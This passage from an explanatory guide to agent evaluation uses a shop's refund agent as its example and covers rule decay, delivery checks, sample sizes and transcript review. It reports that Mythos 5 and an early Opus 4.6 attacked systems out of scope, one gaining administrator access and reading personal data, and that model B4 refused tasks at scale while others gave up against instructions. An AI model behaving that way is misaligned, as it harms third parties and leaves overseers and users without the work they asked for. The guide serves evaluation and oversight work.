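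For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, violations were more common after compaction (59%) than when no rule was given (37%). Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because the summary makes the pending task look normal. But each figure comes from 27 runs, so the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 26 points and could be due to chance.

Neutral text can itself change behaviour, as the neutral prefill seems to have done in Anthropic's replays of the internal research model. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used neutral text to find out why long conversations weaken rules. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools raised the rate of broken rules by about 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Another condition replaced these with similarly structured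 tool descriptions that contained only monitoring vocabulary. Gamage attributes 62% to 100% of the increase to the content of the cloud descriptions. The monitoring descriptions were nearly 30% longer than the cloud descriptions, which makes length an even less likely explanation for these two models.

The position of a rule can matter as much as its wording. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a benchmark of checkable instructions and moved the constraints from the user's message to the system prompt. Models that followed the constraints well in the user's message did not always follow them well in the system prompt.

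The form of the text can matter too. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 wrote notes for itself based on sessions where it had been asked to prioritize speed. The table gives its rate of unsafe actions in later tasks, with and without those notes in its memory.

| Tasks | Without memory | With the notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, first comparison | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| Confirmation, second comparison | 15% | 31% | 16 points |
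| Self-verification, first comparison | 35% | 49% | 14 points |
| Self-verification, second comparison | 7% | 29% | 22 points |

When the memory held transcripts of the same sessions instead, the rates stayed close to those without memory. The request for speed therefore did harm mainly after the model had turned it into a general note. Each comparison needs its own baseline, because a rate of about 30% includes an effect of 12 points in one row of the table and 22 in another.

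### When the rule makes no difference

Suppose the agent pays 20 of 40 unverified customers with the rule and 20 of 40 without it. With so few runs, the rule could still have changed the rate by up to 22 percentage points in either direction, so the shop should do more runs before it concludes anything. If the rates stay equal, the likely explanations are that the rule never reached the model, that the model did not follow it, or that the model already behaves that way without it.

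At a violation rate of 50%, the rule is clearly not redundant. But if the agent had paid one unverified customer in 40 both with and without the rule, the shop would need another test arm to find out whether the model had received the rule.

| Explanation | Violations in both arms | Marker next to the rule | Rule repeated in the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undelivered | High or low | Missing | Fewer violations, if there were many |
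| Ignored | High | Visible | Fewer violations, if position was the problem |
| Redundant | Low | Visible | Little change |

A visible marker shows that text from that part of the prompt reached the model, but a missing marker could mean either that the text never arrived or that the model didn't follow it. In one conversation from *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, the system prompt required the model to write out its reasoning in a scratchpad before every reply. The model did so for seven turns and then left it out for the remaining eleven, so the instruction must have reached it at least once. A marker missing from the first reply is therefore better evidence of a delivery fault than one that disappears later.

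The shop could also reverse the rule in a simulation by telling the agent that refunds need no identity check. If the agent then refunds many more unverified customers, text in that position can influence the model. A low violation rate under the normal rule would then probably reflect the model's default behavior.

Whether a rule is redundant depends on the situations in the test. A rule may add nothing when customers are patient but matter a great deal when they insist on immediate payment. Before deleting a rule that seems redundant, the shop should repeat the comparison with more difficult customers.

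Chen's tasks included company rules and common safety rules. Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, by an average of 50 points. It raised violations of safety rules by only 6 points, and had no effect on violations of the rules against disclosing a customer's social security number or disabling security controls. Models often refuse to do such things even without a rule, so losing the instruction has little effect. The refund rule falls between the two groups, because many models check identities by default but can't determine exactly when this shop requires it without the rule.

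### Rules the model can state but no longer follows

Early work on system prompts mostly tested how many rules a model could follow at once. Mu and colleagues adapted the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between one and twenty rules, each requiring the model to write particular text under a particular condition. They triggered the conditions with prepared messages and checked the replies with simple programs. Pass rates for five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of rules rose to twenty. The test did not involve tools, long conversations or conflicting instructions.

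The prompts Mu and colleagues collected from real chatbots averaged 5.1 such rules, so the twenty-rule condition was unusually demanding. The models are also old. Still, the result suggests that rules can interfere with one another. Removing the refund rule may therefore improve compliance with other rules, so the shop should record violations of all its rules in both arms.

Newer studies examine whether a model keeps following a rule as the conversation continues. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user stated a rule for the whole conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited a different kind of answer. At five points between turns 3 and 12, the researchers made two copies of the conversation. In the first copy, they asked the next question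 and checked whether the answer followed the rule. In the second, they asked the model to state the rule.

The average success rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, but the models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 62.4% of the time. These figures imply about 79 failures among 875 answers, 47 of them from Gemini. The model could still state the rule in 88.6% of all failures, and in 84.4% of those by the six models other than Gemini.

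For these models, then, most failures were not due to a lost instruction. Repeating the rule might still help by making it more prominent, but checking that the software delivered it would not help. The success rate included only responses that also answered the user's current question acceptably, so it somewhat understates how often the models followed the rules. The same method would work for the refund agent, but a model could guess that a shop wants identity checks. The evaluator should therefore ask it to repeat a detail it couldn't guess, such as the rule's exact wording.

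Gamage found a much steeper decline in some models. Each model worked through a simulated software fault and at turn 2 read a file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a report in which the model could break all eight rules.

Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. At turn 13, 63% of its reports contained both the number and the forbidden bullet points. So a visible marker can show that the model received a file even when the model no longer follows a prohibition in that file. If the refund agent ends every message with the marker word, the shop still has to check whether the agent pays unverified customers.

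The decline did not appear in every model. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke the rules, and the difference between required and forbidden items appeared in three of the four models with results for each rule. Mistral's decline is the paper's headline example, so it probably overstates what happens in a typical model. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Zhu and Yuan's flat average.

All of Gamage's arms included the rules, so it is hard to judge how much effect each rule had at turn 16. Almost no model would include the required incident number in every reply without an instruction, so that rule was clearly working. But a model might avoid bullet points in a third of its reports even without the rule against them. If so, that rule no longer had any effect by turn 16. If the model would otherwise use bullet points every time, the rule was still preventing a third of the violations.

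### Reminding Mythos 5 of the scope

Anthropic used replays to test whether an explicit limit would have stopped Mythos 5's attack on real systems. The researchers restored the run near points where the model had taken harmful actions and inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between this message and the point where it had to act.

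| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder had a large effect when it was the latest message, which shows that Mythos 5 could understand and apply the limit. The reminder was not redundant, because the model never stopped without it. Anthropic calls the decline in the reminder's effect a "momentum effect" and suspects that the model's continued activity outweighed the instruction. Anthropic found the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

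All five figures are multiples of 5%, so each condition may have had as few as 20 replays. If so, the fall from 90% to 55% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between one, two and three turns could be.

In the replays, the turns after the inserted reminder seem to have come from the original run, in which Mythos 5 had never received it. In the edited history, the model therefore appears to carry on for up to three turns after reading the limit. The 40% is how often the model stopped after such a history. In a live run, it would probably have stopped straight after the reminder, so the 40% doesn't measure how often a reminder would have prevented the action three turns later.

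Another experiment could separate the passage of time from the effect of apparent disobedience. Anthropic could place three harmless turns after the reminder, such as listing files on an authorised machine, and compare the result with three turns of continued attack. A neutral user message would also be a useful control, because Mythos 5 had worked for a long time without receiving a message and an interruption alone might have changed its behaviour. This is unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 90%, however.

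The lesson for the shop is to put a reminder close to the decision. The harness could add "identity check incomplete" to the result of every order lookup until the customer supplies the code. A reminder at the start of the conversation might have much less effect by the time the customer asks for money.

### Permission to give up

Anthropic also tested an instruction that allowed the internal research model to stop when its target shut down, instead of looking for another way to finish. Under this instruction, if a fault in the environment prevented the model from completing the task, it could end the task with a particular command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason.

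When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model discovered the shutdown, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, as the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. By then it had done more work to find an alternative, and its history contained more reasoning in favour of continuing.

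The instruction changed several things at once. It told the model that stopping was acceptable, gave it a command for doing so, and removed the threat of a penalty. An evaluator could use four arms to separate the effect of permission from the effect of the stop command.

| | No command for stopping | Working command |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about stopping | Original conditions | Means only |
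| Stopping is acceptable | Permission only | Both |

If the model stopped as often with the command alone as with the command and the statement of permission together, the statement would be unnecessary. If it stopped only when given both, testing each one separately would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The early version of Opus 4.6 had repeatedly tried to abandon its exercise with a command that didn't work, so at least for that model, the lack of a working command was a serious problem.

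A refund agent may need a similar way out. If it can only continue the conversation or issue a refund, it may keep trying to satisfy a customer it can't verify. The shop could let it transfer the case to an employee, then measure the fall in improper refunds and the number of unnecessary transfers.

### How much repeated runs vary

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary between runs with the same configuration. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models for four tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied the information supplied, whether the agent kept its reasoning, how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer, the time limit, and the underlying model. They tested all 432 combinations five times on each task, for 8,640 runs in total.

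In 42% of the cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, repeating the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores on the three tasks in the main analysis. Differences between configurations accounted for the other 46.1%. If $\rho$ is this second share, the reliability of an average over $k$ runs is

$$R_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

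A reliability of 1 would mean that only the configuration affected the score. With $\rho=0.461$, one run has a reliability of 0.46, three have 0.72, five have 0.81 and ten have 0.90. This agrees with Wiedmann and colleagues' conclusion that evaluators need about five runs per configuration. When they also included runs in which the agent made no genuine attempt, $\rho$ fell to 0.394, which lowers the reliability of five runs to 0.76.

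Five runs are enough only to distinguish configurations that differ as much as these did. The largest differences came from varying the information supplied, from none to a full recipe for the task. Average scores at the best and worst levels of information differed by 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations of repeated runs, depending on the task. Varying the instruction to check the answer changed the average score by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations with 80% probability takes about $15.7/d^2$ runs per arm, which is fewer than ten for the effect of information but around 1,600 for an effect of 0.1.

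The instruction to check may have had no effect on scores. It had four levels, and with a few hundred finished runs at each level, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.1 between the highest and lowest average scores.

The agents' behaviour also changed little. They compared their answers with some reference in 19% of runs when the prompt did not ask them to check, and in 22% when it told them not to submit without convincing evidence. About three quarters checked only the format. Most agents weren't already doing useful checks, so the instruction was not redundant. When Wiedmann and colleagues supplied a tool that scored the current answer against the correct one, the share of runs that included a comparison with a reference roughly tripled. Part of that increase was use of the tool itself, and few real tasks come with an answer key, but scores also rose on every task for both models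 tested.

An instruction's effect can also depend on the rest of the configuration. More time raised average scores for the largest of the three main models but lowered them for the two smaller ones, although it helped all three finish more often. Information had the largest effect for the main models, but for Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more. The shop's 42.5-point result therefore applies to one model in one harness, and the shop should repeat the test after changing either.

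### How many runs the shop needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the effect the shop wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it needs about

$$n\approx7.84\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

runs in each arm. The costs below use the leaderboard's average price of $1.84 per run.

| Violation rate without → with the rule | Runs per arm | Cost of both arms |
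|---|---|---|
| 50% → 7.5% | 14 | $50 |
| 50% → 40% | 380 | $1,400 |
| 5% → 2.5% | 900 | $3,300 |

Detecting the effect of a rule that halves an already low violation rate takes many more runs than detecting the effect of one that prevents most violations, even though a business may care about both equally. The shop can reduce the number of runs by starting from replays in which the customer has already failed to supply the code, as long as it reports that the rates apply only from that point.

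The experiment should also use the same simulated customers in both arms. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, task difficulty accounted for 52.3% of the variance in scores and the agent's configuration for only 15.9%. If one arm happened to get easier customers, this could easily hide a rule's effect. Comparing the two versions on each customer removes this problem.

The remaining choice is between more customers and more repeats. Suppose the shop tests $m$ customers and runs each of them $k$ times in each arm. If the rule's true effect varies between customers with variance $\sigma_\delta^2$, and repeated runs with the same customer have variance $\sigma_w^2$, the variance of the estimated effect is

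$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_\delta^2+\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

Adding customers reduces both parts of the variance, while adding repeats reduces only the part that comes from variation between runs. With plausible values of 0.09 for $\sigma_\delta^2$ and 0.1 for $\sigma_w^2$, testing 40 customers once in each arm gives a margin of error of about 17 points. Testing eight customers five times each in each arm takes the same number of runs but gives a margin of about 25 points.

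This is consistent with the advice to repeat each configuration five times, because Wiedmann and colleagues had only four tasks and repeats were the only practical way to reduce the noise. According to *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a single run is an unbiased but noisy measure of how a configuration does on a task, and averaging over many tasks reduces that noise. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), average scores over 570 cases had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.7 points across three repetitions. The shop still needs repeats to measure how consistently the agent treats the same customer.

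Testing more instructions also makes a false alarm more likely. Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt one at a time. If the shop does the same with 20 useless lines and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of at least one, provided the tests are independent. *Workerville* (2026) compared agents under many configurations and used the Holm correction for this problem. The correction ranks the results by strength and sets the strictest threshold for the strongest. With 20 tests, that result must have less than a 0.25% probability of arising by chance. The threshold then loosens with each result until one fails. The shop could also repeat the test on new customers for any line that seems to matter.

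## Checks that confirm the model received its guidance

When the shop compares runs with and without its refund rule, it assumes that the model received the rule only in the runs meant to include it. The shop can test this with six checks, in the order below. Each check covers only part of the path from the rule's file to the model.

| When | Check | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
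|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1. Render the full prompt and compare it with the intended text | The harness assembled the right text with these settings | Whether a proxy or the provider changed it later |
| Before | 2. Send a marker instruction by the same route as the real test | Text in that place reached the model | Whether every other rule arrived |
| Before | 3. Test the prompt's factual statements inside the environment | They were true at that moment | Whether they stayed true |
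| During | 4. Save the outgoing request at every call | What left the shop's software | What the provider added or removed |
| During | 5. Look for the rule after each compaction, resumption and hand-over | The rule was still in the request | Whether the model followed it |
| After | 6. Search the transcripts for missing text, tool failures and contradictions | The faults exist, once a person has confirmed them | Faults that nobody searched for |

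### Before the run

The shop renders the prompt by running the harness up to its first call to the model and saving the assembled text, including the tool definitions. A program can then list every difference between this text and the approved version. It should also show every other passage that mentions refunds or identity, so the shop can find any that repeat or contradict the rule.

A settings file can't replace this comparison, because it records only what someone asked the software to do. When UK AISI reviewed 6,390 of its own agent runs, it found that one developer's reasoning models had used hardly any reasoning tokens, even though AISI had set reasoning effort to "high" for every reasoning model. AISI didn't establish whether the setting had failed or the models had reasoned little despite it.

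An evaluator who borrows a benchmark has to assemble instructions from more sources. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw, because the benchmark, the harness and the provider may each supply part of the instructions. The evaluator can render everything except the provider's part. For that part, the provider's reported input token count gives a rough check. Adding the rule to a request should raise the count by about the rule's length. If the count doesn't change, something has probably dropped the rule. But the count doesn't identify the text the provider adds, and may not include that text.

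For the marker test, the shop puts an instruction such as "end every message with the word tamarind" next to the refund rule. The test has to use the same file, folder, harness version, proxy, provider and model name as the real runs. The model name matters because Claude Code treated models differently when companies had given them custom names.

If "tamarind" appears, the instruction almost certainly arrived, because a support agent would hardly ever use the word by chance. If the word is missing, either the instruction didn't arrive or the model didn't follow it. To narrow down the cause, the shop can first paste the instruction directly into a request and measure how often the model follows it. If the model follows it 80% of the time, the chance of ten conversations in a row without the word is only about one in ten million. Even if the longer real prompt cut that rate to 30%, the chance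 of ten misses would be only 3%, so a delivery fault would be the more likely explanation.

A marker shows only that the part of the guidance containing it reached the model. A marker in the system prompt doesn't show whether a separate instruction file arrived, and a marker at the top of a file can arrive even when a length limit has cut off the end. Different markers at the top and bottom would detect that cut, but not a missing passage in the middle. After the test, the shop should remove the markers and render the prompt again, because an odd instruction may affect the agent's behaviour or make it suspect a test.

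Asking the model for its instructions is less reliable, because it may guess the rule, paraphrase it wrongly or refuse to reveal its prompt. Quoting a random code placed beside the rule is good evidence that the model received the rule, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the rule is missing.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends small trial runs before the full test to catch bugs and confirm that the logs are complete. It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a wrong chat template or a change by the provider can make a model perform worse without causing an error. The shop could make this comparison by running a public benchmark through its own software. A normal score would rule out severe faults, but a missing policy rule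 could easily go unnoticed, since GPT-4o's retail score fell only slightly when Yao and colleagues deleted the whole policy.

### Instructions that are false

A prompt can reach the model intact and still mislead it, as the one with the false statement about internet access did in Anthropic's four incidents. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine would have revealed the error, which comparing the rendered prompt with the intended text would not have shown because both contained it.

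The shop should therefore list the factual statements in its prompt and test each one from inside the environment, with the same account and network access as the agent. If the prompt says the identity check sends a code to the customer's phone, the tester should start an identity check and see whether the simulated customer receives the code.

A true statement can also become false during the run. Anthropic reports that the environment automatically shut down the target in the internal research model's exercise after 24 hours. The runs in the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a long run could outlast its target. A check at the start would have found the target working, so the evaluator also has to repeat the important checks during the run and compare the environment's time limits with the longest run the evaluator allows.

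The task also needs a permitted solution, and the prompt has to let the agent find it. AISI says that in some runs of the July exercise, an error in the prompt led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the task only by going outside its scope. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, but the error doesn't fully explain this, because some agents took such actions even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

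The shop can do the same by having a person or a script complete every scenario using only the agent's tools and information. For a customer who can't supply the code, the correct ending might be a refusal or a transfer to an employee. Completing the scenario shows that this ending can be reached, but not that the agent will reach it.

### The stop command that failed

The January 2026 incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the ways of ending a task also need testing. During its hacking exercise, the model gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible to complete.

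The model recognised this and tried to abandon the task with a command, which failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In between, the model looked for other permitted ways to reach the target and found none. It then explored its surroundings, discovered a route to the internet and reached a third party's machine. A file on that machine contained a password, which the model used to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read personal information about one individual. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

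A working command would very probably have prevented the break-in, because the model's first attempt to stop came before it had reached anyone else's machine. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because of the model's attempts to stop. The model's later conduct was still reckless. In its reasoning, it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise 87% of the time, raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party 1% of the time, and never questioned whether it had permission.

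Calling the stop command in a trial run and confirming that the run ended would have caught this fault. Checking beforehand that the task was solvable would have missed it, because the target worked until the model broke it. The harness could also alert a person whenever a stop command fails, which would have given that person eight chances to step in during this run.

For the refund agent, the equivalent is the tool that transfers a customer to an employee. The shop should check that a real or simulated employee receives the conversation, since a "transfer successful" message doesn't prove it.

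### During the run

The shop should save each request as it leaves the last piece of software the shop controls. When the LiteLLM proxy moved system messages to the front of conversations, a log taken before the proxy would still have shown them in the right place. Even the later log doesn't include anything the provider adds, such as the date that apparently disrupted the scheduling test.

A program can search each saved request for the rule and record its position and message role. This is harder after compaction because the summary may reword the rule. A summary that says "Confirm who the customer is before paying" keeps the requirement, but one that says "customer details discussed, refund pending" loses it. After each compaction, a person or a model judge therefore has to decide whether the summary still requires a completed identity check before any refund.

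To test resumption, the shop has to leave some sessions idle for as long as real customers do, then compare the whole next request with the last one before the pause. That comparison would have exposed the Claude Code bug that removed the model's reasoning from the request after an idle hour. Searching only for the rule would have missed the bug, because the system prompt was still in place.

The harness must also save sub-agents' requests and link them to the main run. Otherwise, the shop may find a refund in its database but no record of the instructions that led to it.

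With these records, the shop can separate lost instructions from ignored ones. Suppose it looks at the first model call after each customer says that the code is unavailable. If the rule is missing from that request in a share $m$ of runs, the overall violation rate is

$$v=m\,v_{\text{missing}}+(1-m)\,v_{\text{present}}$$

where $v_{\text{missing}}$ and $v_{\text{present}}$ are the violation rates in runs without and with the rule at that call. If 20 of 100 runs have lost the rule and the agent pays too early in 10 of them, while it pays too early in 4 of the other 80, the overall rate is 14%. The rate is 50% where the rule is missing and 5% where it is present.

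Repairing the software might therefore bring the overall rate down to about 5%, if the missing rule caused the difference. But runs that have been through compaction are longer, and longer conversations may involve more difficult customers, which could also explain the difference. Restoring the rule to the same saved contexts and replaying them, as Chen did with GLM-5.1's summaries, would directly test whether the missing rule was the cause.

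### AISI's review of 6,390 runs

Even complete logs are useful only if somebody examines them. UK AISI, for example, reviewed its logs from nine models that had each attempted 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The models came from two developers and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. AISI labelled them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5 instead of naming them. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

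The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then compared the length and make-up of all the transcripts, including how often each model called its tools. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had GPT-4.1 label individual messages in a subset of the runs.

The most serious fault involved model B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It usually submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness recorded all of these runs as ordinary failures.

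How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of refusal, B4 would almost never have refused all ten attempts at a task, so the effect might have been small. But if B4 always refused the same 30% of tasks, it could have lost up to 30 percentage points. AISI thinks B4 might have scored much higher, but it didn't test this.

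B1, B2 and B3 gave up less openly. They called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness was designed for a call in nearly every one. They often declared a task impossible or asked the user for more information, despite instructions in the system prompt to work without user input. The harness automatically replied with requests to continue, which filled up the context.

The search methods sometimes disagreed. A phrase search found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%, while GPT-4.1 found almost no refusals by B5. The phrase search counted any transcript that contained the words even once, whereas GPT-4.1 labelled messages from only a small set of tasks. An evaluator relying on GPT-4.1 alone might have concluded that B5 had no problem.

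AISI recommended that researchers look for evidence that their experiment measured what they intended, check the results by several methods, and publish the outcome of those checks. The cost of such checks is modest. Having GPT-4.1 look for one kind of statement in 90 long transcripts cost about £30. At that rate, covering all 6,390 runs would have cost roughly £2,100 for each kind of statement, or less if the other transcripts were shorter.

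AISI calls the study's results preliminary, and it checked GPT-4.1's labels only by reading some of them. The tested models are also old, so the rates probably don't apply to current ones. The lesson about scoring depends less on the models, because a pass rate still doesn't show whether an agent tried and failed or never started.

### Searching the shop's own transcripts

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such searches. Tool failures are the easiest faults to find because they leave standard messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied". Cut-off tool results and repeated calls to a failing tool are also useful signs. Searching by phrase works less well for behaviour that models express in many ways. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and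 missed refusals that were worded differently.

A model used as a grader can recognise varied wording, but some models continue the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some report text that isn't there. The guide recommends making the model cite the lines it relies on, so that a person can check them.

Checking only the flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not missed cases. Suppose a search flags 40 of 1,000 refund runs for tool failures, and a person confirms all 40. If the person then reads 100 of the other 960 and finds two more failures, the search has probably missed about 19 failures, or a third of the total. With only two cases found, the number missed could plausibly be from 2 to nearly 70, so the shop would need to read more transcripts before relying on the estimate.

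Reading a few transcripts at random is a poor way to find rare problems. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has a 61% chance of missing it.

The search also has to cover the right transcripts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs it thought might have had internet access. It missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had access, including the run in which Opus 4.6 couldn't stop. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

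Contradictions are harder to find than tool failures because each sentence may look correct on its own. To find them in τ-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues started with suspicious tasks, those that almost every agent failed or on which more capable agents did worse. They gave two model judges the full prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, and asked whether the agent's answer should have passed. They then checked each task by hand.

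Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had received. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated user, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those averages imply that agents had a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, as one would expect if the tasks were broken. But the search began with tasks that agents failed, so removing some of them would have raised the average even if they had only been hard. The manual checks make it less likely that the tasks were only hard, and another team had independently found many of the same faults.

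### What official guidance recommends

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators save the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the environment, and the logs of any model judge. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates and the other settings. They should label each run as debugging, development or final test, since someone could otherwise later mistake a trial with a marker in the prompt for a real result.

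Prompt templates don't show what the harness put into them, so the most important item on this list for an agent is the complete input at every call. NAAIMES formally excludes agent tests, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Its list of common problems includes wrong chat templates and changes by providers, but not instructions lost in compaction or hand-over, so an evaluator who followed it closely could still miss faults that arise only in long runs.

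The US guidance is less settled. In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, presented a draft for public comment, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers both language models and agents, but only in automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of tests. It also encourages evaluators who publish results for agents to describe how they reviewed the transcripts.

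When the test setup causes a failure, METR (2024) allows the evaluator to fix the fault and rerun the task, repair it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. A third party can then read the transcripts to confirm that the evaluator followed the procedure. Counting the run as a success makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. It would be a mistake in the refund test, where the shop could record a customer as correctly handled even though the identity check was broken. The shop should fix the fault and run the conversation again.

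AISI, CAISI and METR agree that reading transcripts is valuable, but they didn't reach that view independently. Researchers from all three co-wrote the guide by Dubois and colleagues, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI contributed several of its own practices to it. The number of faults that transcript reviews have found is a better reason to follow the advice than the agreement among the three organizations.

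Publishing logs would let other people look for faults too. Kirgis and colleagues want logs to routinely accompany new models and benchmarks, with private details removed and access restricted where necessary. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known problems.

NAAIMES does not specify which checks an evaluator with little money should do first. Saving the complete requests is a good first step, because the shop can search them months later but may be unable to recreate them. The table applies the checks to the refund test.

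| Fault | Check that can find it | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The harness never loaded the file with the rule | Compare the rendered prompt with the approved text; send a marker from that file | The rendered prompt, harness version and marker results |
| A proxy moved the rule | Save requests after the proxy | A complete request from an early and a late call |
| The provider added today's date, so the order looked too old to return | Run test orders with known delivery dates and look for wrong refusals | The provider, model version and dates of the runs |
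| A summary dropped the rule | Look for the rule after every compaction | The share of runs that still had the rule when the customer couldn't supply the code |
| A sub-agent paid without having the rule | Save sub-agents' requests and link them to the main run | The number of refunds by sub-agents, with and without the rule |
| The identity check never sent a code | Complete the scenario with a script before the test | The log of the scripted run |
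| The transfer to an employee failed | Test the transfer beforehand and set an alert for failures | The test result and the number of failed transfers |
| The transcript search missed tool failures | Read a random sample of unflagged runs | The number read and the number of missed cases |
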